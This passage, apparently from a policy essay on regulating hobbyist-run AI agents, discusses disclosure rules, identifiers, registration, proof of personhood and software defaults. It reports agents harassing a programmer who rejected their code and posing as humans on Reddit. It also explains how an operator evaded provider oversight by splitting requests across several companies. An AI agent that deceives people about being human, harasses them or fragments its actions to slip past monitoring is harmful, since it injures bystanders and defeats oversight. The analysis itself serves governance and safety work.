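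Even a clear violation of hacking law may never reach court. A volunteer forum would find it hard to show $5,000 in losses, and would spend far more than that on a lawsuit. The law mainly protects companies like Amazon, which can already afford technical measures to block agents.

### What model providers forbid and what they can see

Model providers' rules on undisclosed AI go further than most laws. OpenAI's terms of use forbid people to present its models' output as human-generated. Google's prohibited use policy bans the same claim when the intent is to deceive. Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, requires consumer chatbots, and agents that deal with outsiders, to disclose that they are AI.

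The OpenAI and Google rules are about false claims, so an agent that says nothing about being an AI might comply with them. Anthropic's rule requires a label. An agent on Reddit that invents a history of abuse would break all three. The companies also prohibit harassment, which would include a campaign against a programmer who rejected some code.

A provider can refuse a request or close an account while the agent is still acting, which an ethics committee or a court can't do. Unlike a forum's moderators, it usually also has the operator's payment details.

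MJ Rathbun's operator got round provider oversight by switching between companies. Suppose an agent asks one company's model to summarise a programmer's public work, a second to write a strongly worded opinion piece, and a third to publish a file. The first request looks like research, the second looks like ordinary blogging, and the third is a routine command. None of the companies sees that the programmer has just rejected the agent's code. If one of them closes the account, the operator can change a setting and keep using the others.

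Providers could exchange warnings about abusive accounts, as banks do about fraud. But a personal agent often reads its owner's email and medical appointments, so the more closely a provider monitors for misconduct, the more of this private information it sees. A wrongly flagged operator could also lose access to every major model, with no court to appeal to. Sharing warnings seems reasonable for serious and confirmed abuse, such as threats, but it is too heavy a response to a harmless comment that wasn't labelled as AI-written.

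### Identifiers and registration

Shambaugh had to ask everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether MJ Rathbun was theirs. An identifier tied to the operator would have given him a way to contact that person. For this, the European Commission's guidelines suggest the EU's Digital Identity Wallets, official apps for proving facts about oneself, which could hold electronic certificates showing what an agent is and what it is authorized to do.

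An agent can be identified without publishing its operator's name. A car's number plate lets a witness report a driver without knowing who the driver is. An agent could likewise carry a number that a trusted body can match to its operator. That body could forward complaints and reveal the name only if a court orders it. This would protect an operator with a good reason for anonymity, such as someone whose agent publishes information about a violent gang.

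Many operators would be reluctant to use such an identifier, because it makes an agent easier to block. Perplexity had the same incentive when it declined to identify its assistant to Amazon. Dishonest operators would leave the identifier off or copy somebody else's. Identifiers would therefore work only if platforms verified them and gave agents that carry them some benefit in return. The body that holds the names would also be an attractive target for hackers and for governments looking for their critics.

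A law requiring registration would make identifiers compulsory, and drones provide a precedent for regulating a hobby this way. In 2015, the United States began requiring recreational owners to register drones heavier than 250 grams, for a $5 fee. A court struck down the rule in 2017, and Congress restored it later that year. Most registered drones must now also broadcast an identification signal. Anyone nearby can pick it up, but only the authorities can match its number to a name. Some pilots objected because the signal can also reveal their location.

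A national register would miss many of the worst agents, because a person can copy an agent for free and run it from another country, whereas someone has to buy a drone and fly it in one place. It would also burden people whose agents only sort their email or talk to friends on a private server. Any duty to register should begin when an agent starts contacting strangers or posting where they will read it. Even then, a large platform could keep its own register more cheaply than a government could. GitHub in effect already keeps one by making a person accept responsibility for each machine account.

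Bluesky offers a more modest option in its "labelers", which Condom-Tibau and colleagues describe as independent services that attach tags to accounts or posts. Users choose which labelers to follow and whether to hide tagged content. Volunteers could tag known agents without learning anybody's name or banning anything. They would sometimes tag a person who writes like a machine, so they would need a quick way to correct mistakes.

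### Proof of personhood

Another approach is proof of personhood, which shows that a real and distinct person is behind an account, ideally without revealing who. A service might check somebody's face or passport once, then issue a digital credential that websites can verify without learning the person's name.

In May 2025, after the Zurich experiment, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the company would use outside services to confirm that users were human while keeping them anonymous. In 2026 Reddit began asking accounts that look automated to show that a person is behind them. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most users the trouble but misses any agent that behaves enough like a person. The 13 Zurich accounts, which went undetected for months, might never have faced a check.

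Passing a personhood check proves that a person exists, but not that the person writes the posts. An operator can verify an account and then hand it to an agent. The checks are better at limiting how many accounts one person can run. If each person could verify only one account, the Zurich team would have needed 13 people for its 13 accounts. Someone running 88 agents, the average on Moltbook, would have had to recruit 87 other people or buy their credentials.

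Much of the harm from requiring proof of personhood would fall on innocent people. Some have no passport or recent phone, and some distrust any company that wants to scan their face. People who use Reddit to discuss an abusive partner or their sexuality have good reasons to fear a leak, even from a service that promises to store nothing. Requiring proof from everyone on a support forum could drive away the people the check is meant to protect. The requirement makes more sense for people who want to use an account on a large scale, such as to send hundreds of messages a day.

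### Review and codes for people without an institution

Some hobbyists would like someone to check their plans. Yan, who tested how well people supervise an assistant, had no access to an ethics committee. Commercial review boards are an option, but they can charge thousands of dollars, and the fake surgical gel case shows that an applicant who shops around may find a lenient one.

DIYbio, a network of amateur biologists who work in home and community laboratories, set up a service in 2013 that let them ask professionals safety questions for free. A university or a research association could do the same for agents. An operator would send a one-page description of what the agent will do, whom it will interact with and how it will stop, and a volunteer with experience of online research would reply within a few days. Giving advice would take much less time than a formal review, and the adviser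 wouldn't have to approve anything.

Careful people, who cause the least trouble, would use such a service the most. Others might quote a friendly reply as if it were permission, much as the Zurich researchers described their committee's advice as approval. The service would still help operators who mean well but haven't thought about bystanders. Jacobs, for instance, seems to have been surprised that Wikipedia's editors were upset, and an experienced editor could have warned him in one email.

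Voluntary codes have a similar weakness. Amateur biologists drafted a code in 2011 with commitments to safety and openness. A code for agent operators would be easy to write, but MJ Rathbun's operator, who told the agent "dont ask me", probably would not have read it.

The makers of agent software can get round this by building the code into the defaults, since many people never change them. The software could block a new agent from posting publicly until its operator enters a contact address, save any text about a named person as a draft, and stop the agent after twenty messages a day to strangers. Operators would still be free to tinker because they could remove these safeguards, and malicious operators would do so at once. But carelessness accounts for much of the trouble that hobbyists' agents have caused, and an operator who has to switch off a safeguard at least learns that there was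 a risk and would find it harder to claim afterwards that they had never thought of it.
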